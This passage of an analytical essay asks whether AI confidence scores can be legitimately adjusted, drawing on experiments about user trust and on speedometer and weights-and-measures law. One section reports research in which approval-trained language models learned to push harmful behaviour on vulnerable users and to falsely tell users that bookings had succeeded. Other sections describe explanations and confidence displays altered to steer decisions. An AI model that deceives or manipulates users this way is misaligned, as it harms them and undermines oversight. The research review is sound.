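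In the first experiment, 126 people did ten practice tasks without learning any outcomes, so they could compare the AI only with their own judgement. The researchers then asked them whether the AI was underconfident, well calibrated or overconfident. In a second experiment, another 126 people read before starting whether the AI was overconfident, underconfident or calibrated. During practice, they also learned whether each answer was right and saw the AI's overall accuracy. Everybody then did 30 more tasks without feedback.

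| Average displayed confidence | Noticed the error, no support | Gain in accuracy, no support | Noticed the error, with support | Gain in accuracy, with support |
|--|--|--|--|--|
| 60% (too low) | 29% | 6.5 points | 76% | 7.0 points |
| 70% (calibrated) | – | 11.9 points | – | 12.5 points |
| 80% (too high) | 26% | 7.2 points | 74% | 8.0 points |

Without support, people did worse than the roughly 33% expected from guessing among the three options. Most thought the AI's confidence score was appropriate and relied on it, so they accepted more wrong advice from the overconfident AI and rejected more correct advice from the underconfident one.

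With support, most people recognised the error, but their decisions did not improve. Participants with the overconfident AI followed wrong advice less often than the unsupported group, but they also rejected right advice more often, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. People who learned that the AI was underconfident also trusted its answers less, although an AI that is right more often than its stated confidence implies deserves more trust. Li and colleagues suggest that people judge a badly calibrated AI as they would an arrogant or timid co-worker.

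The second experiment is not evidence that people learn calibration from outcomes. In ten practice tasks, an AI with 70% accuracy gets seven right, while a well-calibrated AI with the same 80% average confidence would get eight. Nobody could reliably tell them apart from one answer, so participants must have recognized the overconfidence mainly from the statement. Even so, about a quarter of these participants gave the wrong answer after reading the right one. The statement may also have encouraged participants to overcorrect, because its example of overconfidence was an AI with 90% confidence and 70% accuracy, a gap twice as large as the real one.

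The researchers ran the two experiments separately and did not randomly assign people between them, which further weakens the comparison between supported and unsupported groups. But within each experiment, where assignment was random, a fixed error of 10 points reduced the AI's benefit by about four to six points of accuracy. Telling people about the error did not restore the lost benefit.

### How many outcomes a user needs

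A standard sample-size formula shows why a 10-point error is so hard to see. Suppose that a display reads p₀ and that the answers behind it are right with probability p₁. The number of known outcomes needed to tell the two apart is approximately:

n = [(1.96·√(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84·√(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₀ − p₁)]²

The value 1.96 limits false alarms to 5% in a test that looks for errors in both directions, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real gap. For a displayed 80% and a true accuracy of 70%, the numerator is 0.784 + 0.386 = 1.170. Dividing by 0.10 and squaring gives a sample size of 137.

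| Displayed confidence | True accuracy | Known outcomes needed |
|--|--|--|
| 80% | 60% | 36 |
| 80% | 65% | 63 |
| 80% | 70% | 137 |
| 80% | 75% | 528 |
| 92% | 80% | 53 |

The last row uses the earlier illustrative rule with α = β = 1. Detecting its adjustment takes fewer outcomes than detecting the 10-point gap at 80%, partly because failures should be rare at 92% and so stand out. Users can act on weaker evidence than a statistician would accept, but they will then correct more displays that were accurate.

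If the adjustment differs between contexts, the user needs the same number of outcomes for each context. A user who learns five outcomes a week for answers marked 80% needs about 27 weeks to detect one 10-point offset. Detecting separate offsets of that size in ten contexts would take her 1,370 outcomes, or more than five years, and she would first have to guess which contexts to separate. If offsets cancel out across contexts she can't tell apart, no number of outcomes is enough, as the earlier table of detection methods showed.

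Users who don't learn the correct answers can still judge an AI by how often it agrees with them, but agreement is a weak substitute for knowing the answer. *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation* (2018) describes ways to estimate an adviser's reliability from agreement, including one that accounts for how confident the person was beforehand. Suppose that a user is right 65% of the time on two-choice questions and that her mistakes are unrelated to the AI's. An AI with 80% accuracy agrees with her 59% of the time, and one with 70% accuracy agrees 56% of the time. A 10-point difference in accuracy therefore produces only a 3-point difference in agreement, and by the same formula she would need about 2,100 answers to detect it instead of 137.

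A user cannot tell from a single AI answer marked 80% whether that figure is accurate. A driver who doubts a speedometer can check it much more easily, by holding the needle at 100 km/h and looking once at a satellite navigation device. If the device reads 94, the speedometer is about 6 km/h high, give or take the device's own small error.

Even a fixed offset is therefore harder to learn for a probability than for a speed. A defender of fixed adjustments can't assume that users will discover the rule through experience, and may have to publish it. The critic's case is also somewhat weaker, because fixed and adaptive scores differ little in practice for someone who sees too few outcomes to correct either.

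### When reliability changes without warning

Some experiments change an automated aid's reliability while people are using it. This resembles re-tuning a confidence score, because the aid's accuracy rises or falls while its display stays the same.

Strickland, Farrell and colleagues (2024), in *How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?*, reanalysed three experiments in which students classified ships with the help of an automated aid. After every classification, participants learned whether the aid had been right and estimated the chance that it would be right next time. Its reliability changed at set points, in one case alternating between 95% and 55% every 40 classifications. Participants' estimates moved in the right direction, but they lagged behind and never fully caught up. The most recent outcome also strongly affected the estimates.

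The learning model that fitted best overall has a slow estimate and a fast one, each of which moves part of the way towards the latest outcome. The person reports the slow estimate unless the two differ by more than a threshold. In one group, the slow estimate moved an average of 3% of the way and the fast one 38%, with a threshold of 35 points.

| Latest outcome | Slow estimate | Fast estimate | What the person reports |
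|--|--|--|--|
| Aid is wrong | 73% | 47% | 73% |
| Aid is wrong again | 71% | 29% | 29% |
| Aid is right | 71% | 56% | 71% |

If an aid is steadily right 75% of the time and its errors are independent, it will get both cases in any given pair wrong one time in 16. This person would therefore sometimes react sharply to a change that had not happened. The slow estimate avoids that mistake but takes a long time to adjust. If the estimate starts at an accurate 95% and the aid's reliability drops to 55%, the estimate will still be at about 67% on average after 40 more outcomes.

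Some participants did not learn. Strickland and colleagues could identify a clear best model for 83% of participants, and among these, a model with no learning was best for 7% to 47%, depending on the group. The share was highest in a group for whom reliability dropped from 90% to 70% for 40 classifications and then recovered. This 20-point drop was the smallest temporary drop they tested, but it was twice the offset that Li and colleagues used.

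Larger and slower changes can also leave people's stated trust unchanged. In *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence*, Holland and Neyedli (2025) had 80 people judge whether 300 images were mostly orange or mostly blue, with help from an aid. The aid's reliability rose in steps from 50% to 100% for one group and fell in steps from 100% to 50% for the other. Participants learned the right answer after every image. The group that started with the reliable aid reported higher trust throughout, but neither group's trust changed in line with the aid's reliability.

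However, people may have learned even if their ratings stay steady. The steady ratings may reflect inertia, which *The Belief Update Gate* (2026) tries to separate from learning in a reanalysis of users' reported beliefs about an AI. People's actions can also differ from what they report. *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation* (Holland, Perry and Neyedli, 2024) describes a similar experiment without feedback that measured how often participants switched to the aid's answer when it disagreed with theirs. Stated trust again stayed flat, but participants tended to switch more often as the aid improved and less often as it got worse. The groups differed clearly, although the trend within each group was weak.

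That result is evidence that people can adapt to a change they haven't been told about. But participants could look at the images themselves, so they had some independent check on the aid. The changes were also gradual, all in one direction and eventually as large as 50 points, whereas an adaptive confidence score could move up on one question and down on the next.

### Unannounced updates

Developers also change the system behind a display when they update a model. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) describes an early experiment on such updates, in which online workers were paid to play a game where an AI labelled objects as defective or not. The AI was right 80% of the time, and players could learn which kinds of objects it got wrong, such as blue squares. They earned 4 cents for accepting a right answer and lost 16 cents for accepting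 a wrong one, or could get the correct label for no gain. Always accepting would break even, since 0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 16 = 0, so players could profit only by learning when to refuse.

Halfway through the 150 rounds, an update raised the AI's accuracy to 85%. When the update only removed old mistakes, players' results improved. When it introduced mistakes on objects the old version had got right, their results fell below those of a team with no update, because they relied on the old pattern of mistakes until they learned the new one. Re-tuning a confidence score could cause the same kind of drop without any change to the model, if users had learned which scores to discount.

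These players at least had a visible pattern and immediate feedback. Mohanty, Lim and Luther (2025), in *What Lies Beneath?*, tested whether people notice a change of model. They asked 252 people to find matches for American Civil War portraits using one of two face recognition models, chosen at random in each of eight rounds. The models performed very differently in the researchers' tests. The older one returned 378 possible matches on average, while the newer one returned 20 and ranked the right matches much higher.

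After each round, participants said whether the model had changed since the previous one. They were right in 48.9% of 1,764 comparisons, which is about chance. They reported a change 57% of the time when the model had changed and 62% of the time when it had not. They judged mainly by how accurate the model seemed. Differences in the number of results each search returned did not significantly affect their answers, even though the screen showed that number.

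Participants rated the newer model as more accurate without knowing which one they were using, so they could see some of the difference in quality. But they could not tell whether the difference came from a new model or a different photograph. Users of an adaptive score would have the same problem, since they rarely see the same question twice. A confidence of 90% in one answer and 70% in the next might reflect different levels of model confidence, or the same level adjusted by different amounts.

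A notice can help users when updates are occasional. *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) cites research by Pareek and colleagues in which just telling users that a model had changed helped repair their trust after failures. It also cites a finding by Zhang and colleagues that users often keep trusting a system after an update makes it worse. *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025) argues that users take longer to adapt when they don't understand how a model's reasoning has changed, a problem it calls "update opacity". An adaptive score would need a notice every time its offset changed, and unless the notice gave the size of the change, users would still have to estimate it from outcomes.

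### Errors confined to one context

In principle, a user could learn a separate correction for each context. The closest evidence on whether people do this comes from a betting game in *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues, 2023). For each of 60 questions, participants saw an AI's answer and confidence, bet up to 10 cents on whether the answer was right, and then learned whether it was. The questions were fictional, so nobody could look up the answers.

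One group saw ten normal questions, then five on which the AI was highly confident and wrong, then 45 more normal ones. Their bets afterwards averaged about 5 cents, compared with 7 cents for people who saw only normal questions. The five misleading scores therefore made people more cautious for the rest of the session, although the other scores were still a good guide. People who saw more of these mistakes recovered slowly. Those who saw nine judged the AI correctly 72% of the time up to the fortieth question and 84% after it, compared with 92% throughout for those who saw none.

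The researchers then mixed trivia and mathematics questions and confined the confident mistakes to one type. Bets fell by 0.94 cents for the affected type and by 0.53 cents for the other. Participants distinguished between the two, which supports the idea that people can learn context by context. But trust fell more than half as much for the other type, whose scores had never been wrong in this way, even though the screen labelled each question's type.

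This result is a problem for an operator who inflates scores only where users are too sceptical. Inflation makes more of the AI's mistakes look confident, and users who discover those mistakes may discount unaltered scores elsewhere. Dhuliawala and colleagues point out that their findings don't contradict those of Vodrahalli and colleagues, who did not study the effect of miscalibration over time. The two experiments suggest that inflated scores could improve users' first few decisions and damage later ones, but nobody has followed the same users through both stages.

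### Case-by-case adjustment remains untested

No published study appears to have tested whether users can notice or correct for an operator's case-by-case adjustments to confidence scores. The closest research in psychology uses human advisers whose honesty changes. In *Test-retest reliability of behavioral and computational measures of advice taking under volatility*, participants bet on a lottery over 153 rounds, using a pie chart of the true odds and a video of an adviser. The adviser was helpful for a while, then switched rapidly between helping and misleading participants.

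*Neural Dynamics of Social Cognition* describes a model for this kind of task in which people estimate both how helpful the adviser is and how fast that is changing. The more changeable they believe the adviser to be, the more each new outcome can move their estimate. People can use such a strategy when changes last long enough. In *Inferring on the Intentions of Others by Hierarchical Bayesian Learning*, one player adapted to an adviser who turned from helpful to misleading halfway through the game. Another player, whose adviser consistently misled him, relied almost entirely on the chart.

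Faster learning doesn't help when the offset changes with every question, because users can't predict the next offset from the last outcome. A user who suspected this could protect herself only by giving the score less weight, as that second player did with his adviser. That would reduce the operator's influence, but she would also lose whatever information the score still carried about the answer.

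A direct test could build on Li and Steyvers's design. One group would see scores raised by a fixed rule, and another would see scores raised by the same amount on average, but with an offset that varied from question to question. Both groups would answer for themselves before seeing the AI's answer, and the scores for its right and wrong answers would overlap, as they do in practice. If the group with varying offsets learned just as well, the critic would have to drop the claim that adaptive errors are harder to learn. If neither group learned, the problem would lie with adjusted probabilities in general.

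## Whether it matters that the adjustment aims at the user's reliance

Critics say that a gauge shows a quantity, while a designer chooses a tuned confidence score for the response it will produce in the user. Defenders answer that the speedometer's margin and the Balmoral clock's extra minutes were also chosen for their effect on people.

Both sides can be right, because "aims at the user" may refer to the designer's intention, to the information the rule uses or to the result it maximises.

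### Intention, input and objective

Suppose two cars both show 92 km/h at a true speed of 80, the largest overstatement the law allows. One maker wanted to keep drivers from speeding, and the other thought a car that seems fast would sell better. Drivers of both cars see the same reading despite the makers' different intentions.

In a third car, software shows 92 to drivers with a record of speeding and 80 to everyone else. Both readings are inside the band, which depends only on the displayed and true speeds. But the displayed speed now depends on the driver as well as the car's true speed.

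The *objective* is the quantity that the software is built to maximise or minimise. It can differ from the designer's intention. For example, a designer may want people to decide well but set the software to maximise how often they accept the AI's answer, because acceptance is easier to measure.

The adaptive procedure described earlier works with either objective. When Carla is 65% sure of her own answer, she follows the AI if it displays confidence above 75%. When Emil is 75% sure of his, he follows it if it displays confidence above 65%. The table assumes that Carla, Emil and the AI are all calibrated, and that the software changes the score only when doing so serves its objective.

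| User | Model confidence | Display if the objective is good decisions | Display if the objective is acceptance |
|--|--|--|--|
| Carla | 70% | 76% | 76% |
| Carla | 60% | 60% (unaltered) | 76% |
| Emil | 70% | 64% | 70% (unaltered) |

In the first row, both objectives lead to the same display, so Carla can't tell from her screen which one the software is using. In the second row, accepting the AI's answers makes her less accurate, because she would get 65 of 100 such answers right alone and gets 60 by following the AI. In Emil's case, software tuned for acceptance shows him the true model confidence, which is enough to make him give up a better answer, while software tuned for good decisions alters it. This is the reverse of what critics might expect.

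### One model of behaviour with two targets

The closest experiment altered explanations rather than confidence scores. Li and Yin (2024), in *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, asked people to judge whether a person earned more than $50,000, whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, and whether a piece of text was biased or toxic. Participants saw an AI's recommendation and an explanation that gave each feature of the case a score for how much it had contributed to the recommendation. The unaltered explanations came from LIME and SHAP, two common methods for estimating such scores.

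The researchers first collected decisions from 42 to 80 people per task and trained a small neural network to predict them. It predicted between 65% and 79% of decisions correctly on data held back from training. They then searched for explanations that would lead this simulated person to a chosen decision:

choose e′ to minimise loss(H(x, m, e′), t), subject to sign(Σe′) = m

Here x is the case, m is the AI's recommendation (+1 or −1), e′ is the altered set of scores and H is the predicted human decision. The loss grows as H moves away from the target decision, t. The condition requires the altered scores to add up in favour of the AI's recommendation, so that the explanation doesn't openly contradict it.

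The two versions of the adjustment differed only in their target, t. To improve decisions, the researchers took t from a statistical method that combines independent human judgements with the AI's, because the combined judgements were generally more accurate than either alone. To make decisions unfair, they set t to "over $50,000" for every man and "not over $50,000" for every woman, and based it on race or political leaning in the other tasks.

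The table shows the results compared with ordinary explanations. A false positive is, for example, a prediction of high income for someone who doesn't have one. Unfairness here means the difference in error rates between groups. A dash marks an effect that the paper does not list as significant.

| Task | Tuned for accuracy | Tuned for bias, gap in false positives | Tuned for bias, gap in false negatives |
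|--|--|--|--|
| Income | More accurate | Less fair (p < 0.05) | – |
| Reoffending | More accurate | Less fair (p < 0.05) | – |
| Biased text | More accurate | – | Less fair (p < 0.01) |
| Toxic text | No significant difference | Weak evidence (p < 0.1) | – |

Nearly 1,200 people took part, with 46 to 92 seeing each type of explanation in each task. The evidence that the method can push decisions either way is fairly good, though the bias showed up in different measures for different tasks. The accuracy result has a further weakness because the researchers recruited its participants in a separate round, so they did not randomly assign people to the accuracy-tuned or ordinary explanations. They did adjust for differences in age, education, trust in AI and other factors.

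The critic's complaint about gauges applies to both versions. The search started from random numbers and did not draw on the AI, so the altered scores did not describe how the AI had reached its recommendation. Even participants who made better decisions had a false account of the AI's reasons. By contrast, the fixed rule that Vodrahalli and colleagues tested at least kept more confident answers ranked above less confident ones.

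The behaviour model used features of the case and no information about the individual participant. Its adjustments therefore varied from case to case but were not personalised, and an operator could build a similar model without keeping a record of each user's weaknesses.

### Equal ratings don't show that nobody noticed

Participants gave the altered and ordinary explanations similar ratings for transparency, usefulness, comprehensibility and satisfaction, and reported similar trust in the AI. Li and Yin conclude that people generally failed to detect anything abnormal. The ratings are weaker evidence than a direct test, because each participant saw only one type of explanation and had nothing to compare it with, and the ratings did not cover whether the explanation had been altered. Modest differences in the ratings could also have gone undetected. If ratings on a five-point scale have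 a standard deviation of 1 point, comparing two groups of 80 gives an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.44 points.

A direct test might show people an ordinary and an altered explanation of the same recommendation and ask which was altered. The earlier experiment on miscalibrated confidence by Li, Yang and colleagues came closer to this by asking participants whether the AI was overconfident.

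A later study shows that people can notice an influence without changing their ratings of the AI. In *Annie, Are You Okay?*, Rahman, Cowan and Desai (2026) asked 240 people with experience of investing to rank three unnamed drug companies as investments, discuss them with an AI and rank them again. The AI argued for a ranking that the researchers had assigned in advance, regardless of what the participant thought. For half of the participants, it used the same facts about the companies but tied its arguments to the participant's circumstances and values, such as their job, income and age.

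With these tailored arguments, 59.2% of participants changed their ranking, compared with 35.0% without them. The tailoring also roughly doubled the odds of a larger move towards the AI's ranking. But participants' ratings of the AI did not detectably change on any of seven measures, including its correctness, intelligence and trustworthiness. In an unplanned further analysis, the data were consistent with only small differences on all the measures but likeability.

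Participants noticed the tailoring, and on average they still moved further towards the AI's ranking. On a seven-point scale, they rated how much the advice seemed to draw on their personal situation at 5.57, compared with 3.39 without tailoring. They also felt more influenced by the AI (5.20 compared with 4.46). Someone who had looked only at the seven ratings could have concluded, as Li and Yin did, that participants had detected nothing.

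The method also depends little on the merit of the advice, since the tailored arguments moved people towards whichever ranking the researchers had given the AI. The task had no right answer, so the result can't show whether anyone chose better or worse. Tailoring didn't detectably change participants' confidence in their rankings or how likely they said they were to invest.

### Personal details are not always persuasive

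Another experiment from 2026 gives a reason to doubt that personal details are the main source of influence, and therefore that a ban on personalised adjustment would remove most of the danger. Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026), in *Personalized to Persuade*, asked 407 people in the United Kingdom whether to approve a budget that experts recommended for the risks of a fictional flood barrier. An AI assistant then argued that the experts had exaggerated the risks. Some versions of the assistant explained the arguments through the participant's work, studies or hobbies, and some were warm, with praise and emojis.

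The plain version, neutral in tone and not tailored, was the most persuasive. Tailoring alone and warmth alone each made the fall in participants' confidence in the experts about 7 points smaller on a 100-point scale. The version with both was about as persuasive as the plain one. Decisions hardly differed across versions, with 54% to 60% of the participants who had first approved the budget rejecting it after talking to the assistant.

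The two studies used personal details differently, which may explain why tailoring helped in only one of them. A person's income and values are relevant to which shares suit them, but a hobby is irrelevant to a flood budget. Yazan and colleagues suggest that the added references may have diluted the arguments or made the attempt to persuade more obvious, but they did not test either explanation.

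Untailored assistants had considerable influence in both studies. In the investment study, 26.7% of participants changed their ranking after talking to an AI that adapted neither its arguments nor its style to their profile. In the flood study, the most persuasive assistant was untailored, so a regulator who allowed only untailored assistants would have approved it. Whether a rule takes the user as an input is therefore a poor guide to how strongly it affects them.

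### When approval is the objective

Personal details become more worrying when software is rewarded for treating a few users differently. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained language models to win approval from users simulated by other language models. In each round, the model produced replies, the simulated users gave them a thumbs up or down, and training made the approved kind of reply more likely.

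In one setting that resembled therapy, users described a temptation such as drug use. In one version, 98% of them approved of sound advice and 2% approved when the chatbot encouraged the harmful behaviour. The trained model learned to encourage the 2% and to behave appropriately with nearly everyone else. In another setting, a booking tool failed and users could not see the error. The model learned to tell them the booking had succeeded, because admitting the failure earned a thumbs down.

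The model learned to target vulnerable users because doing so raised approval, which was its training objective. The designer's intention did not cause this behaviour. The training included no instruction to deceive anyone, and a company could collect thumbs-up ratings in the sincere hope of pleasing its users.

Using another model to filter harmful conversations out of the training data did not always help. The booking assistant stopped falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded, but it learned to talk users out of booking instead, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language also failed to detect the targeting. When 2% of users were vulnerable, the trained model scored no differently from the original.

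The simulation can show what training does if a vulnerable minority exists and leaves recognisable clues, but not how many real users belong to that minority or how they would react. Williams and colleagues wrote the vulnerable users' descriptions to suggest that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, although the targeting also appeared when the text did not call them gullible. They accept that the simulated feedback is not representative of real users in every setting, but argue that it is plausible for a small minority, which is all that is necessary for their result. They did not test real users, which they say would have been expensive and ethically difficult.

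A confidence display gives an operator fewer ways to manipulate users than a conversation does, because the operator can change only a number or a phrase. But an operator that rewarded the software for every accepted answer would create a similar incentive. The software would earn the most reward by raising scores for users who respond to higher scores, whether or not the AI was right.

### Confidence trained on a listener's reaction

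Adding correctness to the objective can produce the opposite result. *LACIE* (Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal, 2024) trained language models to express confidence according to how a listener would react. One model answered trivia questions in several ways. A second model, playing a listener who didn't know the answers, accepted or rejected each reply. The researchers usually blanked out the answer itself, so the listener had to judge by how sure the reply sounded.

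Training then favoured replies in this order:

1. right and accepted, or wrong and rejected (equally good)
2. right but rejected
3. wrong but accepted

The researchers ranked the third outcome last because they considered misleading a listener worse than losing a good answer. They note that this ranking may not suit every application.

The method aims directly at the listener's reliance, yet it made the expressed confidence more informative. For the model used in the later test on people, the chance that the simulated listener would find a right answer more acceptable than a wrong one rose from 54% to 74%. A coin toss would give 50%. When trained on correctness alone, with no listener, the same model reached only 58%.

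In that test, five people judged about 80 answers from each version of the model, excluding questions whose answers they already knew. The number of wrong answers they accepted fell from 32 to 17, while the number of right answers they accepted hardly changed (31 and 30). Five people are too few to show how the public would respond, and the trained model sometimes sounded rude in its confident answers. The test also used one trained model for all listeners, so it did not measure the effects of personalised training.

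If the researchers had rewarded the model whenever its answer was accepted, right or wrong, its best strategy would have been to sound certain every time. Some ordinary training already encourages this. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues cite evidence from Zhou and colleagues that models trained on human feedback are worse calibrated than models trained without it, because the feedback penalises hedging.

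This experiment weakens the critic's claim that a display can't both aim at a reaction and report a quantity. A speaker who wants to be understood has to consider how a listener will interpret the words. Li and Steyvers estimated that a display has to show about 30% for a new user to believe 50%. Showing 30% for that reason would be an adjustment aimed at the user, but its purpose would be to convey the true figure of 50%. Showing Carla 76% for an answer with a 70% chance of being right also depends on predicting how she will read the number, but its purpose is to get her to act on the answer.

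### Changing the user's confidence instead

An operator could also leave the AI's score alone and change how sure users feel about their own answers. *The Impact and Feasibility of Self-Confidence Shaping for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* proposes this as a way to improve reliance. In its experiment, 121 people read short summaries of company results, predicted whether each share price would rise or fall, and then saw an AI's prediction. The researchers divided the answers by high and low self-confidence and counted how often people switched when the AI disagreed.

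| User's confidence in their own answer | Accepted the AI when it was right | Accepted the AI when it was wrong |
|--|--|--|
| Low | 41.2% | 43.2% |
| High | 27.9% | 20.9% |

The paper claims that shaping self-confidence can improve the joint performance of people and AI by nearly 50%. That figure is the relative increase in how often people accepted correct advice, which rose about 13 percentage points, from 27.9% to 41.2%, and not a 50% gain in accuracy. The researchers also compared answers that people already felt more or less sure about, rather than changing anybody's confidence, and those answers may have differed in other ways, such as difficulty.

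If the differences are causal, lowering everyone's confidence would raise acceptance of right advice by 13.3 points and of wrong advice by 22.3. It would therefore improve accuracy only if the AI were right in more than 22.3 / (13.3 + 22.3), or about 63%, of the cases where it disagreed with the user. To do better, an operator would have to predict when the AI was right, just as with an adjusted score.

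The proposed tool is the wording of the case. The researchers wrote positive, neutral and negative versions of each summary with the same facts, and found that people felt surer after reading the emotional ones, though the correlation between strength of sentiment and self-confidence was weak (0.22). They also trained simple models that predicted with about 67% accuracy whether a person's confidence would be high or low. A future system could reword a summary when such a model predicted that the reader would be too sure or not sure enough.

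In such a system, the AI's confidence score could be as accurate as any gauge, while the operator influenced how much users relied on the AI by changing the material around the score. A rule that protected only the score would not prevent this. Changing the surrounding material could also be at least as serious as changing the score, since an investor might reasonably care more about a slanted summary of a company's results than about an inflated score.

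### Why a carmaker's motives matter less

A carmaker's objective has little effect on a speedometer's accuracy because the law limits the error. Confidence scores have no comparable limit, so what the software maximises matters much more. Defenders of adaptive tuning can't learn this from the speedometer comparison, and Li and Yin's results show why they need to know it. The same method made decisions more accurate with one target and less fair with another.

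A designer could borrow the band as well as the idea of a deliberate error. If the offset could never exceed 5 points, then at a model confidence of 70% the system could show Carla at most 75%, which isn't enough to change her mind. It could show Emil 65%, which is enough to keep him with his better answer. The limit would restrain an operator who wanted acceptance above all else, but it would also prevent the adjustment that helps Carla, and people close to their threshold would still be easy to push either way.

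Tuning for accuracy is easier to defend than tuning for acceptance, but it is harder to do. Software can record immediately whether a user accepts an answer, but evidence of whether the answer was right may arrive much later or never. Williams and colleagues point out that companies can collect user feedback at no cost and that user satisfaction also serves their commercial interests. An operator who starts out wanting better decisions may therefore tune for acceptance simply because the data are available. Some choices, such as how to rank three reasonable investments, have no correct answer, so a defender can't justify an adjusted score by saying that it makes people right more often.

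## Who can check and correct the display from outside

If an operator stops tuning confidence scores for accuracy and starts tuning them for acceptance, only someone with access to the operator's records could detect the change, and only someone with authority over the operator could reverse it. Speedometers have long had both kinds of oversight.

### How an authority approves a speedometer

Under UNECE's speedometer regulation, a manufacturer applies to a national authority for approval of each vehicle type and submits one representative car for testing. The application includes the speedometer's technical constant (the relation between the turns or pulses it receives and the speed it displays), its tolerance, and the range of tyre sizes. The authority can use these figures to come close to working out the margin that makers don't disclose to the public.

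If a car's top speed is above 150 km/h, testers drive it at 40, 80 and 120 km/h and compare the displayed speed with readings from instruments accurate to 0.5%. At 80 km/h, these instruments may be wrong by up to 0.4 km/h, while the permitted band for the displayed speed is 12 km/h wide, so measurement error could hide only a very small breach.

Before granting approval, the authority must also verify that the manufacturer can keep later cars consistent with the tested one. Afterwards it may inspect the control methods at each factory at any time, and normally does so every two years. If the results are bad, it must make sure the manufacturer corrects production, and it may withdraw the approval and notify the other countries that apply the regulation. The manufacturer must report every change to the type, and the authority decides whether to order another test.

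These checks don't cover later changes in the error caused by worn or replacement tyres. They also take place under known conditions, a weakness that Volkswagen's software exploited in emissions tests. But a driver with a satellite navigation device can repeat the essential part of the speedometer test on their own.

The 2025 text of the regulation adds protection for odometers, which matter to used-car buyers. The displayed distance must be within 4% of the true distance, and manufacturers must protect the stored and displayed figures against manipulation under their cyber security systems. Until September 2030, countries must still accept approvals under the previous version that authorities first issued before September 2028.

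A security system run by the manufacturer protects better against a dishonest seller than against a dishonest manufacturer. The 4% limit restrains the manufacturer, but the test can be as short as 10 km. If an odometer counted distance differently for different drivers, as the lawsuit against Tesla alleges, one short drive by a professional tester might not reveal it.

### Scales and pumps that favour their owners

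Measurement law is stricter where an instrument's owner profits from its error. In the United States, many state and local authorities adopt *Handbook 44* (2025), a set of requirements from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) for commercial scales, fuel pumps and similar devices. Because perfect accuracy is impossible, each device has a *tolerance*, the largest error an inspector will accept.

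A shopkeeper might treat the tolerance as an allowance and set a scale to overcharge by just less than the limit. NIST's *Fundamental Considerations Associated with the Enforcement of Handbook 44 Codes* says that owners "should not take advantage of tolerances" by deliberately setting equipment at or close to the limit, and that repairers should not stop once a device is barely within it. That passage is guidance, but in places that adopt it, NIST's *Handbook 44* requires anyone who adjusts a device to bring its errors as close to zero as practicable.

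The handbook also has a rule for catching owners who ignore this. Equipment at one place of business fails if its errors are "predominantly" in the owner's favour, even when each device is within tolerance. The definition in the Illinois General Assembly's *Section 600.770 Maintenance of Equipment* (2008) covers a business where most devices err in its favour and the average error exceeds half the tolerance. Suppose the tolerance is 1% and a filling station has ten pumps, each delivering 0.6% less fuel than it shows. The station fails under this definition even though each pump would pass on its own.

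None of this applies to the speedometer in a private car, whose maker may choose any margin within the permitted band. A fuel station makes money whenever its pumps deliver less than they display, while a carmaker usually gains little when drivers think they are going faster than they are. Measurement law therefore allows a deliberate error in speedometers but forbids a much smaller one in fuel pumps, so a defender who cites the speedometer is relying on the more lenient rule.

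How the operator makes its money determines which case an adjusted confidence score resembles more. A hospital that adjusts scores for its own doctors has little reason to want them to accept wrong answers, but a company that charges by use has a motive like the filling station's.

An auditor could adapt Illinois's test to confidence scores by checking whether most offsets push users towards the AI. This would expose an operator that inflated every score slightly. It would also flag an operator that raised scores only for people like Carla, who ignore advice that is better than their own judgement, so the auditor would still need to know whether the changes had improved decisions.

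NIST's handbook also requires a device to repeat its indications within tolerance, so a scale that showed different weights for the same bag of flour depending on the customer would fail. But the handbook allows automatic calibration mechanisms if they do not make fraud easier. An instrument may therefore keep adjusting itself to be more accurate, and an operator who regularly recalculates the T in temperature scaling is making the same kind of adjustment to an AI's displayed confidence.

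### What an auditor of confidence scores needs

Inspectors of commercial devices also need to know who has changed the settings. An adjustable electronic device must have either a seal that breaks when someone makes a change affecting its accuracy or another safeguard, such as an electronic record of changes. If the settings can be changed with a removable memory card, the record must give a running count of changes, the setting, the date and time, and the new value. An inspector can demand a printed copy. A software update that affects measurement also counts as a change.

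The handbook never requires this kind of record to hold more than 1,000 entries, which is plenty for a fuel pump. An adaptive system that displayed a million scores a day, each with its own offset, would fill a 1,000-entry record in about a minute and a half. The system's operator would have to log every display as well as every change to the rule.

| Record | What an auditor can do with it |
|--|--|
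| Model confidence and displayed confidence for every answer | Calculate each offset |
| The information about the user and the case that the rule used | Find out what raises or lowers a score |
| The rule, its objective and every earlier version, with dates | Reproduce past displays and see when the objective changed |
| Outcomes, where known, for each group of users | Check calibration and see who gains or loses |
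| The same data for some randomly chosen users with unaltered scores | Estimate whether the adjustment improves decisions |

With these records, an auditor can run the stored information through the version of the rule in force that day and check that it produces the number the user saw. She can then change one input at a time. If she replaces Carla's details with Emil's, keeps the model confidence at 70% and sees the display drop from 76% to 64%, she has found a personalised adjustment without waiting to learn who was right.

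Outcomes alone would make the work much slower. NIST's guidance says that the error and uncertainty of an inspector's reference standard must together be less than a third of the tolerance. Suppose a regulator limited offsets to 5 points and an auditor tried to meet the same standard by counting right answers among those displayed at 80%. The usual 95% margin of error would have to satisfy:

1.96 · √(0.8 · 0.2 / n) ≤ 0.05 / 3

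This gives about 2,200 known outcomes for each group of users at that one displayed value. An auditor who has the model confidence can find the offset with a single subtraction.

But the operator writes the log and could falsify it. The auditor can check the displayed figures independently against users' screenshots. If 5% of the entries were false and the auditor compared 60 randomly chosen screenshots with the log, the chance of missing every false entry would be 0.95⁶⁰, or about 5%. The screenshots don't show the model confidence, so the auditor would have to check it by running a stored copy of the model on some of the same cases.

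Full logs also create a privacy risk because they contain each user's mistakes and habits, so careful auditors would replace names with codes and limit who could read the logs.

### Why a few sample screens are not enough

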